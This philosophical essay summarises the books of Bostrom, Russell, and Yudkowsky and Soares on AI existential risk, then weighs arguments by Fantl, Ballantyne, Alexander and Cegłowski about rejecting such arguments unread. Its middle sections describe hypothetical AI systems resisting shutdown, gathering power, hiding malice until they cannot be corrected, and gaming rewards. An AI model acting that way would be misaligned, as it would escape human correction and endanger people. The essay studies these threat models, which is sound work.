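# Dismissing the Case for AI Existential Risk Without Reading the Books

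## The books, their argument and the ways of dismissing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several authors have argued in books that whoever builds such a system could destroy everyone, and many people reject the argument without having read any of them. These people may be closed-minded, or they may be doing what everybody has to do with most alarming books. To judge which, a reader needs to know the argument and what a particular person is doing when she "dismisses" it, because the word covers several different things.

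### Three books

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a hedged academic book. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, divides it into three parts: how superintelligence might come about, why the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and what people could do about it. Bostrom writes in the preface that he expects to have made many mistakes, and after reviewing the expert forecasts he concludes only that "the topic is worth a closer look." He sets out to argue against what he calls the null hypothesis, the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book.

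Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the leading AI textbook, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes it, Russell starts with present-day troubles such as algorithmic bias and explores the rest mostly through a household robot called Robbie and his owner Harriet. The review describes his claim as much weaker than the ones Bostrom dwells on: if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than humans, and people should worry about that. Russell is hard on his critics, saying he has yet to see a reasonable objection. He proposes that engineers build machines that treat human instructions as evidence about what people want, and that stay unsure they have understood.

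*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a popular book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a far stronger thesis. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once gave a newspaper columnist a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene.

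Soares has since stated the thesis more softly. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome", but he also cites a weaker view, which he says has become mainstream among AI researchers, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compared the book's title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. He allowed that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but said it is common sense to stop the bus before arguing about the odds.

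A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and with the 10 percent version too, but may still accept Bostrom's claim that the subject deserves a closer look.

There is considerable pressure to read the newest book. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* lists it first among key books on the subject. In their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) count Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who praised the book, and offer a thousand free electronic copies for readers to send to friends.

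### The argument they share

Without what is peculiar to each author, the argument goes like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and sooner or later somebody probably will.
2. The goals it ends up with may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Most goals, including harmless-sounding ones, give a capable system reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.
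4. Once a superintelligence was acting on those reasons, humans could not correct it.

Therefore, building one carries a serious risk of human extinction or of humans permanently losing control of their future. Yudkowsky and Soares reach their stronger conclusion largely by strengthening the premise about goals from "may differ" to something close to "will differ, fatally".

In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons to think people can build such a thing: executives openly plan to do so, AI systems may automate AI research, and no law of physics prevents silicon from matching brains. Bostrom adds that software has lasting advantages over biology because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

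Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess program "wants" to win because it defends its queen and lays traps; they do not attribute feelings to it. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes Russell making a similar point about machines' goals. His concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make good decisions in the service of a badly chosen objective.

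Proponents give two reasons why an AI's goals could come out wrong. The first is that intelligence alone does not make a system care about people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system could use that skill to count grains of sand. The second reason is that engineers reward a system for something they can measure, which may differ from what they wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects small examples of this, though he is a critic of the argument. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began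 hoarding keys and ignoring the chests.

The numbered list leaves out another assumption, that a superintelligence would pursue long-term goals rather than only answer questions, as one might hope. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, criticizes the 2025 book for relying on this assumption and barely defending it.

The authors expect people to be hopelessly outmatched if they try to correct an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They also compare alignment, the work of giving an AI system goals that match what people want, to building a space probe, because some faults show up only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it. Russell answers the suggestion that people could just switch the machine off by saying that a malicious and capable system would hide its malice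 until they no longer could.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals lead an agent to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It is the least familiar part of the argument, and the part that critics and defenders have worked on most carefully. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

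An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. More resources usually help too, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and a modest goal protects against this less than one would think. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there really are 32, then check again. Each check helps less than the one before, but if using the resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

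A simple example shows where the "most" comes from. Suppose an agent gets outcome A if someone switches it off, and can choose between B and C if it stays on. If its preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no ties, it ranks A first one time in three, so two times in three it does better by staying on. With ninety-nine outcomes available if it stays on and one if it is switched off, the figure rises to 99 in 100.

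Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the idea in general form. His agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility. A goal is convergent, roughly, if a randomly drawn utility function makes it rational to pursue that goal more often than not. He finds that power is convergent in this sense, but that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case the books are about. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, because it is unclear how hard it will be to train bad tendencies out of a system.

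Drawing goals at random represents ignorance about which goals an AI system will have. Nobody trains AI systems that way, and Thorstad's objection begins around this point. The claim that power would help an agent is weaker than the claim that the agent will pursue it. The argument needs a much stronger claim still, that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes the strong claim.

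Bostrom himself limited the thesis, allowing that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has powerful rivals or lacks an easy way to turn raw matter into something useful. But he did not accept that an agent with no rivals and a goal like computing the digits of pi would hold back for humanity's sake. Much of the dispute is over whether training would produce an agent so indifferent to everything else, which Thorstad doubts.

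### Four things "dismissing" can mean

To dismiss an argument is to treat it as not worth weighing, either by calling its conclusion false or by refusing to consider it. People use the word for at least four responses, which can be illustrated with an imaginary non-reader named Ruth, who runs the payroll for a chain of garden centres. She saw *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a bookshop and has since read one review of it. Her brother, who has not read the book either, was convinced by a video about it and keeps asking her what she thinks.

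Ruth can leave the book on the table. That is a decision about her evenings, and it commits her to no opinion about machines. To defend it she needs the sort of reason anyone gives for not reading a book: there are others she would rather read, or she cannot see what she would do differently afterwards. She could decline to read it and still suspect that it has a one-in-five chance of being right. In real life the motives mix. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, a blogger with a list of other AI books to get through, ruled this one out because the title struck him as hyperbole, and left a free copy unread. He was saving time, but he was also passing a verdict of sorts on the contents. (He did read it eventually, because people he respects kept recommending it.)

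When her brother presses her, Ruth might say that she doesn't know. If she means it, she is suspending judgment, neither believing nor disbelieving that superintelligence would kill everyone. That is reasonable only if her evidence leaves the question open. She didn't need to meet this condition to leave the book unread, because she wasn't yet taking a position on how strong her evidence is. Reading the book might not change her mind. The Argument's reviewer was unsure beforehand whether anyone could shape an AI's wants so that it does not kill us, and was still unsure at the end.

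Suppose someone who hasn't read the books puts the odds that their conclusion is true at one in a thousand. Her credence, meaning her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is then 0.001. A lack of evidence either way doesn't justify a credence that low, so she needs evidence against the conclusion. That evidence might come from outside the books, such as a long run of failed doomsday predictions or the views of experts she trusts who are unworried. She doesn't have to know which premise is false.

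Ruth does commit herself to a view of the four premises as a group. If they are read as flat predictions that together entail catastrophe, the probability that all four come true is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. (Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise version of the argument Thorstad uses, conditions each premise on the earlier ones in this way.) At 0.8 for each step the product is about 0.41, and at 0.5 it is about 0.06. To get down to 0.001, Ruth needs an average of roughly 0.18 per step, or one step that she thinks nearly impossible, so mild doubts about every premise are not enough. The product is also only a minimum for her credence in catastrophe, because AI might ruin humanity by some route that the argument does not mention.

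Finally, Ruth might comment under the review that the argument is nonsense because you can always pull the plug. This is a public claim about an argument, and other people may rely on it. Thinking the conclusion is unlikely does not support her claim, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. She needs to know what the authors say about pulling the plug, and her objection has to hold up against their answer. Thorstad shows how much work a careful objection takes. He writes out the premises, notes several that other critics attack, picks instrumental convergence, separates the claims that its defenders run together, and goes through the leading defences. He claims that those defences fall short, but does not claim to have shown that AI is safe.

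### How well a person can know the argument

"Hasn't read the books" is about as loose a description as "dismisses the argument". People's acquaintance with the case comes in degrees:

- The title alone. It gives Ruth the conclusion and the authors' tone. It is easy to misread even so: Soares told Exame that the first word is "if", while a shopper glancing at the table may take the whole for a forecast.
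- A review, a summary or a video. Here she gets the argument as somebody else has cut it up. Kraus organises the 2025 book around three open questions, about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds one. The Argument's reviewer finds three explicit premises and two unstated ones. A reader of either would come away with a somewhat different idea of where the weak points are.
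- One book. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Introduction*, say that they wrote theirs to stand on its own and cover the entire core argument. Someone who has read only Russell has met a milder claim with a remedy attached.
- Several books, which let her see what the authors share and what only one of them believes.
- The books together with the replies. Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections in the supplement, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page accompanying a video, links to critiques by Carlsmith, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, and by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

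The order is only approximate. Someone who has worked through Thorstad's paper but read none of the three books may understand instrumental convergence better than someone who read all three on holiday. Ruth read Kraus's review, so she knows that the authors think AI systems "grow" goals that nobody chose, and she has read about their cavalry regiment. She has not come across Russell's answer about the off switch or Bostrom's 32 paperclips, and she cannot tell from the review how much else it left out.

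## Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Ruth doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone, but she couldn't tell her brother which step of the argument is wrong. He thinks that if she can't answer the argument, she ought at least to become less sure of herself. Some philosophers disagree. They think a person can reasonably go on rejecting an argument even if she has never read it and couldn't find its flaw if she did.

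### The dogmatism paradox

The idea comes from a puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke. Gilbert Harman discussed it in print in 1973, and Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, retells it in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Suppose a librarian knows that Tom stole a book.

1. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it points to something false.
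2. The librarian knows that he stole it, so she knows in advance that any such evidence is misleading.
3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.

Therefore, the librarian should disregard whatever Tom's lawyer shows her. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows something could stop listening to the other side, and few people are willing to accept that.

Harman answers that people can lose knowledge. Before the lawyer turns up, the librarian does know that any evidence in Tom's favour would be misleading. Then a witness swears that Tom was abroad that week. The librarian's evidence as a whole may now be too weak for her to know that Tom did it. If so, she no longer knows that the witness is misleading her, and she has no excuse for ignoring him.

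This deals with a librarian who has heard the witness. It gives her no reason to go and find him. If she skips the hearing, she still has her old evidence and, on the face of it, her old knowledge. Ruth is in that position, since she hasn't opened the book. (Learning that there is unread evidence may weaken a belief all by itself, but that is a separate problem.)

### Fantl's argument

Fantl goes much further than Harman. He thinks someone who knows a controversial claim can study an argument against it, find every step convincing, fail to spot a flaw, and still know the claim while keeping full confidence in it. He calls such arguments "apparently flawless". He admits the label is awkward because it covers trick proofs that 1 = 0, and everybody can tell something is wrong with those.

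He starts with cases that nobody disputes. Most people can't say where Zeno's arguments against motion go wrong, yet they know that things move. Someone who misses the division by zero in a trick proof that 1 is 0 still knows that the conclusion is false. A murderer learns that the police found another person's fingerprints on the weapon. He can't explain how they got there, and they might well convince a jury that he is innocent, but he still knows that he did it.

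The murderer has an advantage that people in ordinary disputes lack, because he remembers the killing and the jury doesn't. Fantl therefore concentrates on arguments that would persuade plenty of people even if they had all of one's own evidence. He thinks such arguments exist on both sides of most public controversies. His reasoning about them goes roughly like this:

1. Laypeople know some controversial things, for example that vaccines don't cause autism.
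2. For any such thing, there could easily be a counterargument that a layperson would find flawless. Clever people want to produce one, and they will often use methods that she can't check.
3. A layperson's evidence can be good enough for knowledge even though such an argument could easily exist.
4. Evidence that good will sometimes still be good enough once she actually meets the argument.

Therefore, a layperson can sometimes go on knowing something after she has met an argument against it that she cannot fault.

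The argument depends mostly on step 4. Fantl illustrates it with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees destruction in his home country and wants to turn back. The mirror's owner reminds him that he had decided to go on knowing that bad things might well be happening there. Seeing the destruction shouldn't make much difference to a decision that already allowed for it. Fantl thinks that, in the same way, a person who expected somebody to come up with a clever argument against her view learns little when somebody does.

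The "sometimes" in step 4 matters because a person who only just knows something can lose that knowledge after a small setback, and evidence she had no reason to expect can do more damage. Fantl thinks this is why Harman was right about the librarian, who had no reason to expect good evidence in Tom's favour.

Fantl borrows a point from the philosopher Thomas Kelly to argue that staying confident after losing an argument need not be arrogant. Someone may fail to find a flaw because there is none or because she isn't good enough at finding flaws, and a modest person will take the second explanation seriously. Fantl says that clever people are constantly producing misleading arguments that he can't fault.

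Fantl's main case is a reader who has tried hard to find the flaw in an argument and failed. He thinks it may be easier for someone who hasn't looked to keep her knowledge that the conclusion is false, because she might well find the flaw if she did look. So if he is right about the reader who fails, Ruth is no worse off for not having read the argument, at least on this reasoning.

Keeping one's knowledge does not by itself justify ignoring the argument, so Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, adds two premises. The first is that people should do whatever the facts they know give them decisive reason to do, so someone who knows that her glass contains petrol should not drink it. The second is that if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion. It follows that people should disregard arguments they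 know to be misleading. This is step 3 of Kripke's puzzle, and Fantl accepts both it and the puzzle's uncomfortable conclusion in cases where people do keep their knowledge.

### Why an amateur may keep her knowledge more easily

Fantl's most surprising claim is that knowing less can help. He argues that failing to find a flaw in an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound when the person looking would probably have missed a flaw even if there were one. Likewise, a thousand heads in a row is strong evidence that a coin is biased, but a single head is almost none, because fair coins often land heads.

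He puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Let M mean that an argument is misleading, and let AF mean that a particular person finds it apparently flawless. Then:

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF)

The left side is how sure she should be that the argument is misleading after she fails to find a flaw in it. P(M) is how sure she was before. If misleading arguments of this kind look flawless to her about as often as all arguments of this kind do, the other two terms nearly cancel and she should stay about as sure as she was.

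Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an amateur and an expert both start out 98 percent sure that an argument's conclusion is false. The amateur finds no flaw in 60 percent of arguments with false conclusions and 70 percent of arguments with true ones. After failing to find a flaw in this argument, she should still be 97.7 percent sure that its conclusion is false. The expert also finds no flaw in 70 percent of arguments with true conclusions, but she finds none in only 2 percent of those with false conclusions. If she can't find a flaw in this argument, her confidence that its conclusion is false should fall to 58 percent.

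One objection is that if Ruth is too ignorant to judge the other side's argument, she may also be too ignorant to judge her own. Fantl agrees that she needs some advantage in judging her own side, and he thinks laypeople often have one. A layperson who can't assess a scientific paper that denies global warming can still tell that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree it is happening, and she has a lifetime of practice at deciding whom to believe. She would not have this advantage if her confidence came from her amateur reading of temperature records.

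Fantl discusses two cases in which being an amateur doesn't justify dismissing contrary evidence. In the first, a surgeon tells a patient that his wrist is fractured, and the patient knows it on the surgeon's word. His employer then sends him to the company doctor, where he sees his own X-ray on the desk with a note that no fracture is visible. He can't read X-rays, but he should still become much less sure, because an X-ray like that is surprising if the bone is broken. He would have less reason to change his mind if he had expected the company doctor to produce something misleading. In the second case, a person doesn't believe in mammals with 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one. If she then seems to see one walk past, she can't dismiss the sighting on the grounds that she is no zoologist, because her disbelief was based only on the lack of sightings.

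### Ballantyne's and McCormick's objections

In 2024 the Canadian journal *Dialogue* published a symposium on Fantl's book. Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher who studies how people should conduct inquiries, thought that a reflective amateur can't take much comfort from her ignorance. She should reason that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, and that she should do the same. Fantl replies that she could just as well reason that the argument was bound to look good to her, that its conclusion is false, and that an expert could therefore find the flaw. Which reasoning she should follow depends on whether she still knows that the conclusion is false. He concedes that she may lose that knowledge if she learns that an expert has looked for a flaw and found none.

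Fantl's reply is consistent, but someone who merely thought she knew would tell herself the same things. He doesn't deny this. When Ballantyne asked whether the book was meant as guidance, Fantl said that its advice is not to lower your confidence when you know you are right, and that it contains little about when you know this. He compares his principle to the rule that a gun is safe to shoot if it is empty, which is true but can get someone killed if the shooter is wrong about whether the gun is empty.

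Fantl and Ballantyne also disagree about gut feelings. Fantl holds that a person can sometimes know something solely because it feels obvious to her, unless there is a defeater, something that removes or weakens her justification. Ballantyne objected that amateurs have never had a fair sample of the evidence from which to develop a sense of what is obvious. Fantl answered that nobody needs to study moral philosophy to know that certain atrocities are wrong, and that laypeople often have much more than a feeling to go on. The atrocity example is good, but it doesn't help much with the question of how an unfamiliar machine would behave.

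Ballantyne also wondered whether open-mindedness might just be a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl pointed out that a scholar could spend his life studying Zeno's arguments without ever taking seriously the idea that nothing moves. For Fantl, an open mind requires a willingness to become less confident if one can't find a flaw in an argument. By that standard, Ruth could read all three books in full and still be closed-minded.

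Miriam Schleifer McCormick, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, accepts most of this. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) agrees that people rarely owe an open mind to claims they know are false, but she disputes Fantl's further conclusion that they should often refuse to discuss those claims at all. Fantl argues that people who admit that nothing will change their minds tend to put others off, while people who hide it are being deceptive. McCormick imagines a friend who has lost his job, spends months stuck at home and starts repeating the QAnon conspiracy theory. She could listen to him and ask how he came to believe it, hoping he will change his mind, without pretending that he might change hers. Similarly, people can talk to a friend who takes heroin without pretending to be undecided about the drug.

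Fantl thinks this can work between close friends or for someone with unusual charm. But the QAnon friend wants point-by-point answers to his websites, and he might reasonably lose interest in talking to somebody who has ruled out learning anything from him. Fantl compares hiding this closed-mindedness from him to an estate agent hiding that the sellers are Nazis.

McCormick seems right that there are honest ways to have such a conversation, and Fantl's examples mostly show that they are difficult. If so, Ruth could have a good reason to read the book even if she knew it was wrong, because her brother is frightened and she would like to be able to talk to him about it.

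### Epistemic learned helplessness

Fantl's argument is for people who know they are right, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, addresses people who can't tell whether they are. His *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a light revision of a January 2013 post, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus used to be a comet. Alexander found Velikovsky completely convincing, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He realised that he would believe almost anything about the ancient Near East if somebody argued for it well. He now trusts archaeology professors, and if someone presents him with a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but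 won't change his mind.

He defends this as correct reasoning about probability. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then an argument's sounding convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior, the credence he had before he heard it. This is the limiting case of Fantl's formula, in which the amateur fails to find a flaw in true arguments as often as in misleading ones.

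Alexander thinks the policy is right for most people most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. Even the cleverest people he knows use it on some arguments. He has never heard a good answer to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He suspects some educated terrorists went wrong because they had never learned to distrust a good argument.

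He himself applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He also concedes that if something everyone takes for granted is wrong, only people without this defence can discover it.

A stricter tradition holds that someone who can't judge the arguments should have no opinion. Fantl quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that a person who doesn't know the other side's reasons, or can't refute them, has no ground for preferring either view and should suspend judgment. He also quotes the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who said that a man with no time to study a question properly should have no time to believe anything about it. Fantl rejects this because a person may have good evidence that she can judge, such as agreement among experts. Alexander could give the same answer about Velikovsky, since he trusts the professors.

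Without the professors, Alexander's position is much weaker. A prior is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and it may just be the first persuasive thing a person heard. If Ruth's brother adopted learned helplessness today and took his present beliefs as his prior, he would keep believing the video. Alexander presumably means the view a person held before hearing any clever arguments, but many people had no view on a subject as new as superintelligence.

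### Cegłowski and the outside view

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, applied Alexander's idea to AI in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb that October. He recalls driving home through the Vermont woods at night, listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and sometimes having to pull over because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says he gets the same feeling when he reads AI scenarios. Many of the people who believe these scenarios are extremely clever and can out-argue others, but he thinks this is very little evidence of whether they are right. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk ten years later.

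Cegłowski had clearly read some of Bostrom's book, though he may not have finished it. He lists six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs, and he quotes a passage about tiny factories turning out nerve gas and mosquito-like missiles, which he could have found without reading the rest. He also objects to the argument itself. He says great intelligence may not be enough to control people, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. He also says a brilliant machine might have no ambitions, since the smartest person he ever met spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Another of his objections describes how AI worked in 2016, so it needs checking before anyone repeats it today. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), which MIRI published the following January, tries to answer the objections in detail.

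Cegłowski calls all of this the inside view, which means judging an argument on its merits. He also recommends the outside view, which he illustrates with strangers in robes who come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems unanswerable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and the householder concludes from everything she knows about people like that that they belong to a cult.

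Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how similar claims have turned out, without examining its details. A person picks a group of similar claims, finds out what proportion were true, and uses that as her credence, or at least as her starting point. This has advantages for someone in Ruth's position, because she doesn't need to understand the argument and a brilliant speaker can't change the proportion.

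Ruth's answer depends on which group of warnings she compares the fear of AI with. Cegłowski calls this fear "Religion 2.0", and if it belongs with prophecies of the end of the world, she should give it almost no credence. But it could belong with engineers' warnings about their own machines, which are sometimes right. Counting the correct predictions is also difficult, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

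Cegłowski's opening example is awkward for his argument. He says that in 1945 somebody asked the physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which he calls a legitimate concern. To a layperson it must have sounded at least as mad as anything in Bostrom. The physicists would have dismissed it if they had taken an outside view based on end-of-the-world stories, but they did the calculation instead. Cegłowski points out that they could trust their answer because physicists understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody can even define general intelligence. That is a fair reason to doubt Bostrom's predictions, but also to doubt anyone who is sure there is no danger.

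In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, he also complains that people who believe in superintelligence must think AI research matters more than malaria, war or starving children, because every future human life depends on it. He is right to be suspicious of an idea that makes its believers stop caring about everything else. But any real threat to the whole human future would be enormously important, so the importance believers give this one can't by itself show that it is imaginary.

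Fantl considers a method much like the outside view but hesitates to rely on it. He suggests that if arguments with a certain kind of content have fooled people before, perhaps nobody needs to take the next one seriously. He would like to use this method to dismiss *The Bell Curve* without reading it. The 1994 book's authors thought that genes probably play some part in racial differences in IQ scores. Fantl adds in a footnote that people may be prone to fear new technology, and so may too easily accept arguments that some new invention is dangerous. But he notices that opponents of abortion can reason the same way by comparing arguments about fetuses with old arguments that slaves weren't fully human. Similar reasoning from science's past mistakes would discredit today's science. He still hopes that some restricted version of the method works.

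### Does Ruth know that the books are wrong?

Fantl allows people to disregard an argument only if they know that its conclusion is false. The three books all conclude that building a superintelligence carries a serious risk of catastrophe. To know that this is false, Ruth would have to know that the risk is negligible, which is much harder than correctly believing that the catastrophe won't happen. Most people correctly believe that their house won't burn down this year, but they still insure it because the risk isn't negligible.

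Expert testimony is the best source of such knowledge in Fantl's examples. It works for vaccines and global warming because the experts overwhelmingly agree. AI experts don't agree that superintelligence would be safe. Russell wrote both the leading AI textbook and one of the alarming books, and Bengio praised another. Ruth can reasonably have some doubt about the danger because some qualified people think the fear is misplaced, but she can't learn that there is no serious risk from a profession that is divided about it. If she assumed that nobody who understands AI is worried, learning about Russell should affect her much as the X-ray affected the patient.

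Ruth might rely on her feeling that the whole idea is absurd. Fantl accepts that a person can know something this way, but says she loses that knowledge if she has good reason to think her sense of the obvious is unreliable on the subject. Ruth has such a reason, because her sense of what computers do comes from payroll software and films, and the books are about a machine that would differ from both.

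Or she might say that no AI has wiped anybody out so far. Her evidence is like that of the person who had never seen a 37-legged mammal, but worse. Someone would probably have found a 37-legged mammal by now if there were any, whereas the authors don't predict a catastrophe until someone has built a superintelligence.

The outside view may do better than any of these, since a long run of false alarms could justify a low credence. But it may not be low enough for Ruth to know that there is no serious risk. That depends on which predictions count as similar, and she can't work that out without learning something about what the books say.

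So Ruth probably can't use Fantl's argument, though some people may be able to. Alexander's suits her better. Suppose she gives the conclusion a credence of 0.2 and is as poor a judge as the amateur in the earlier example. If she read the book and found nothing wrong with it, her credence should rise to about 0.23. Reading the book would hardly help her decide whether its conclusion is true, and that is a respectable reason not to read it.

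This gives her no reason to disbelieve the conclusion, though. If she starts at 0.2 and refuses to let a clever argument move her, she stays at 0.2. Alexander says he wouldn't admit even the slightest possibility that the new theory about the Bronze Age was right, but he gets most of that confidence from the professors. Sticking with his prior would leave him where he started. If Ruth has no evidence of her own and no expert consensus to rely on, Clifford's advice suits her better than Fantl's, and she should tell her brother that she doesn't know.

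Learned helplessness is a good reason for Ruth not to leave her job or give away her savings because of one persuasive book, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Somebody who already thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster has reasons to want governments to be careful that don't depend on how well Yudkowsky and Soares write. Ruth would also have to be as wary of the critics. Cegłowski told his audience that he wanted to vaccinate them against Bostrom's argument, and he did it with a very funny talk. If she can't trust her own judgment of a convincing argument for doom, she has the same reason to doubt it when the joke about Hawking's cat convinces her.

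## What unread books do to justified confidence

Ruth has decided to tell her brother that she doesn't know. Her manager, Martin, hasn't read any of the three books either, but he once heard a podcast that made fun of one of them, and he puts the chance that their conclusion is true at one in a thousand. He knows that the books run to hundreds of pages and that he couldn't say what is on most of them. Some philosophers think this alone should make him less sure. Others think that in a different job his confidence could be unjustified even if he had never heard of the books.

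### The argument from unpossessed evidence

Nathan Ballantyne, who doubted that amateurs could take much comfort from their ignorance, has an argument about unpossessed evidence, meaning evidence or arguments that a person knows or should expect to exist but hasn't seen. He set it out in a 2015 paper, "The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence", and again in his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). In simplified form, Martin would have to reason like this:

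1. There are serious arguments on this question that I haven't seen.
2. I have no good reason to think that they support my view, or that they fail if they oppose it.
3. If so, I should be less confident than the evidence I have seen would otherwise make me.

Therefore, I should be less confident.

Ballantyne's reasoning applies equally to Ruth's brother, whose 95 percent confidence that AI will kill everyone is based on a video. He hasn't read Thorstad's paper or any other critic.

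Step 3 is too strong as stated. If a person expects to respond sensibly to what she reads, her current credence should equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects a book to make her less sure on average, she should already be less sure. Ruth gives the conclusion a credence of 0.2. If she thinks the books are as likely to lower it to 0.1 as to raise it to 0.3, knowing about them gives her no reason to change it.

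Martin has a harder problem. Suppose he admits a one-in-ten chance that reading Russell carefully would raise his credence to 0.05. Even if it would fall to zero in the other nine cases, the average is 0.005, five times his current credence. He must either raise his credence to at least 0.005 or claim that the chance of Russell having this effect is at most one in fifty, and it is hard to see how he could know that about a book he hasn't opened. Similarly, if Ruth's brother admits a one-in-five chance that the critics would lower his credence to 50 percent, he should already be at most 90 percent sure. So unread arguments most undermine confidence near either end of the scale.

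Martin could adopt Alexander's policy of letting no book move him very far, but he would be relying only on the podcast, without the support Alexander has from archaeology professors.

The amount of unread material can't be what matters. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking damages the lungs has read the medical literature, but they are still justified because no competent person thinks the literature shows that cigarettes are harmless. Some philosophers who reject Ballantyne's own formulations would therefore limit the argument to evidence that competent people take as a reason for doubt. Under that limit, Martin can still ignore a flat-earth book, but not a book whose author wrote the leading AI textbook.

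Ballantyne also worries about how people got their evidence. He calls a sample of evidence fair if the process that produced it was equally likely to produce any other sample of the same size. Taken literally, this is a bad standard, because a random dozen of everything written about AI would be mostly junk. Martin would learn more from a few classic works chosen by specialists on both sides. But he got his podcast from a friend who shares his opinions.

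Martin can keep his confidence if someone reliable has read the books and explained to him why they fail, or if he learns that they only repeat arguments he has already dealt with. He can also keep it if he has grounds for distrusting the source. Fantl (2020), reviewing *Knowing Our Limits*, mentions research on nicotine addiction paid for by tobacco companies, which a person can discount without reading it. Martin can't rely on his original reasons alone, because the unread chapters may contain objections to them.

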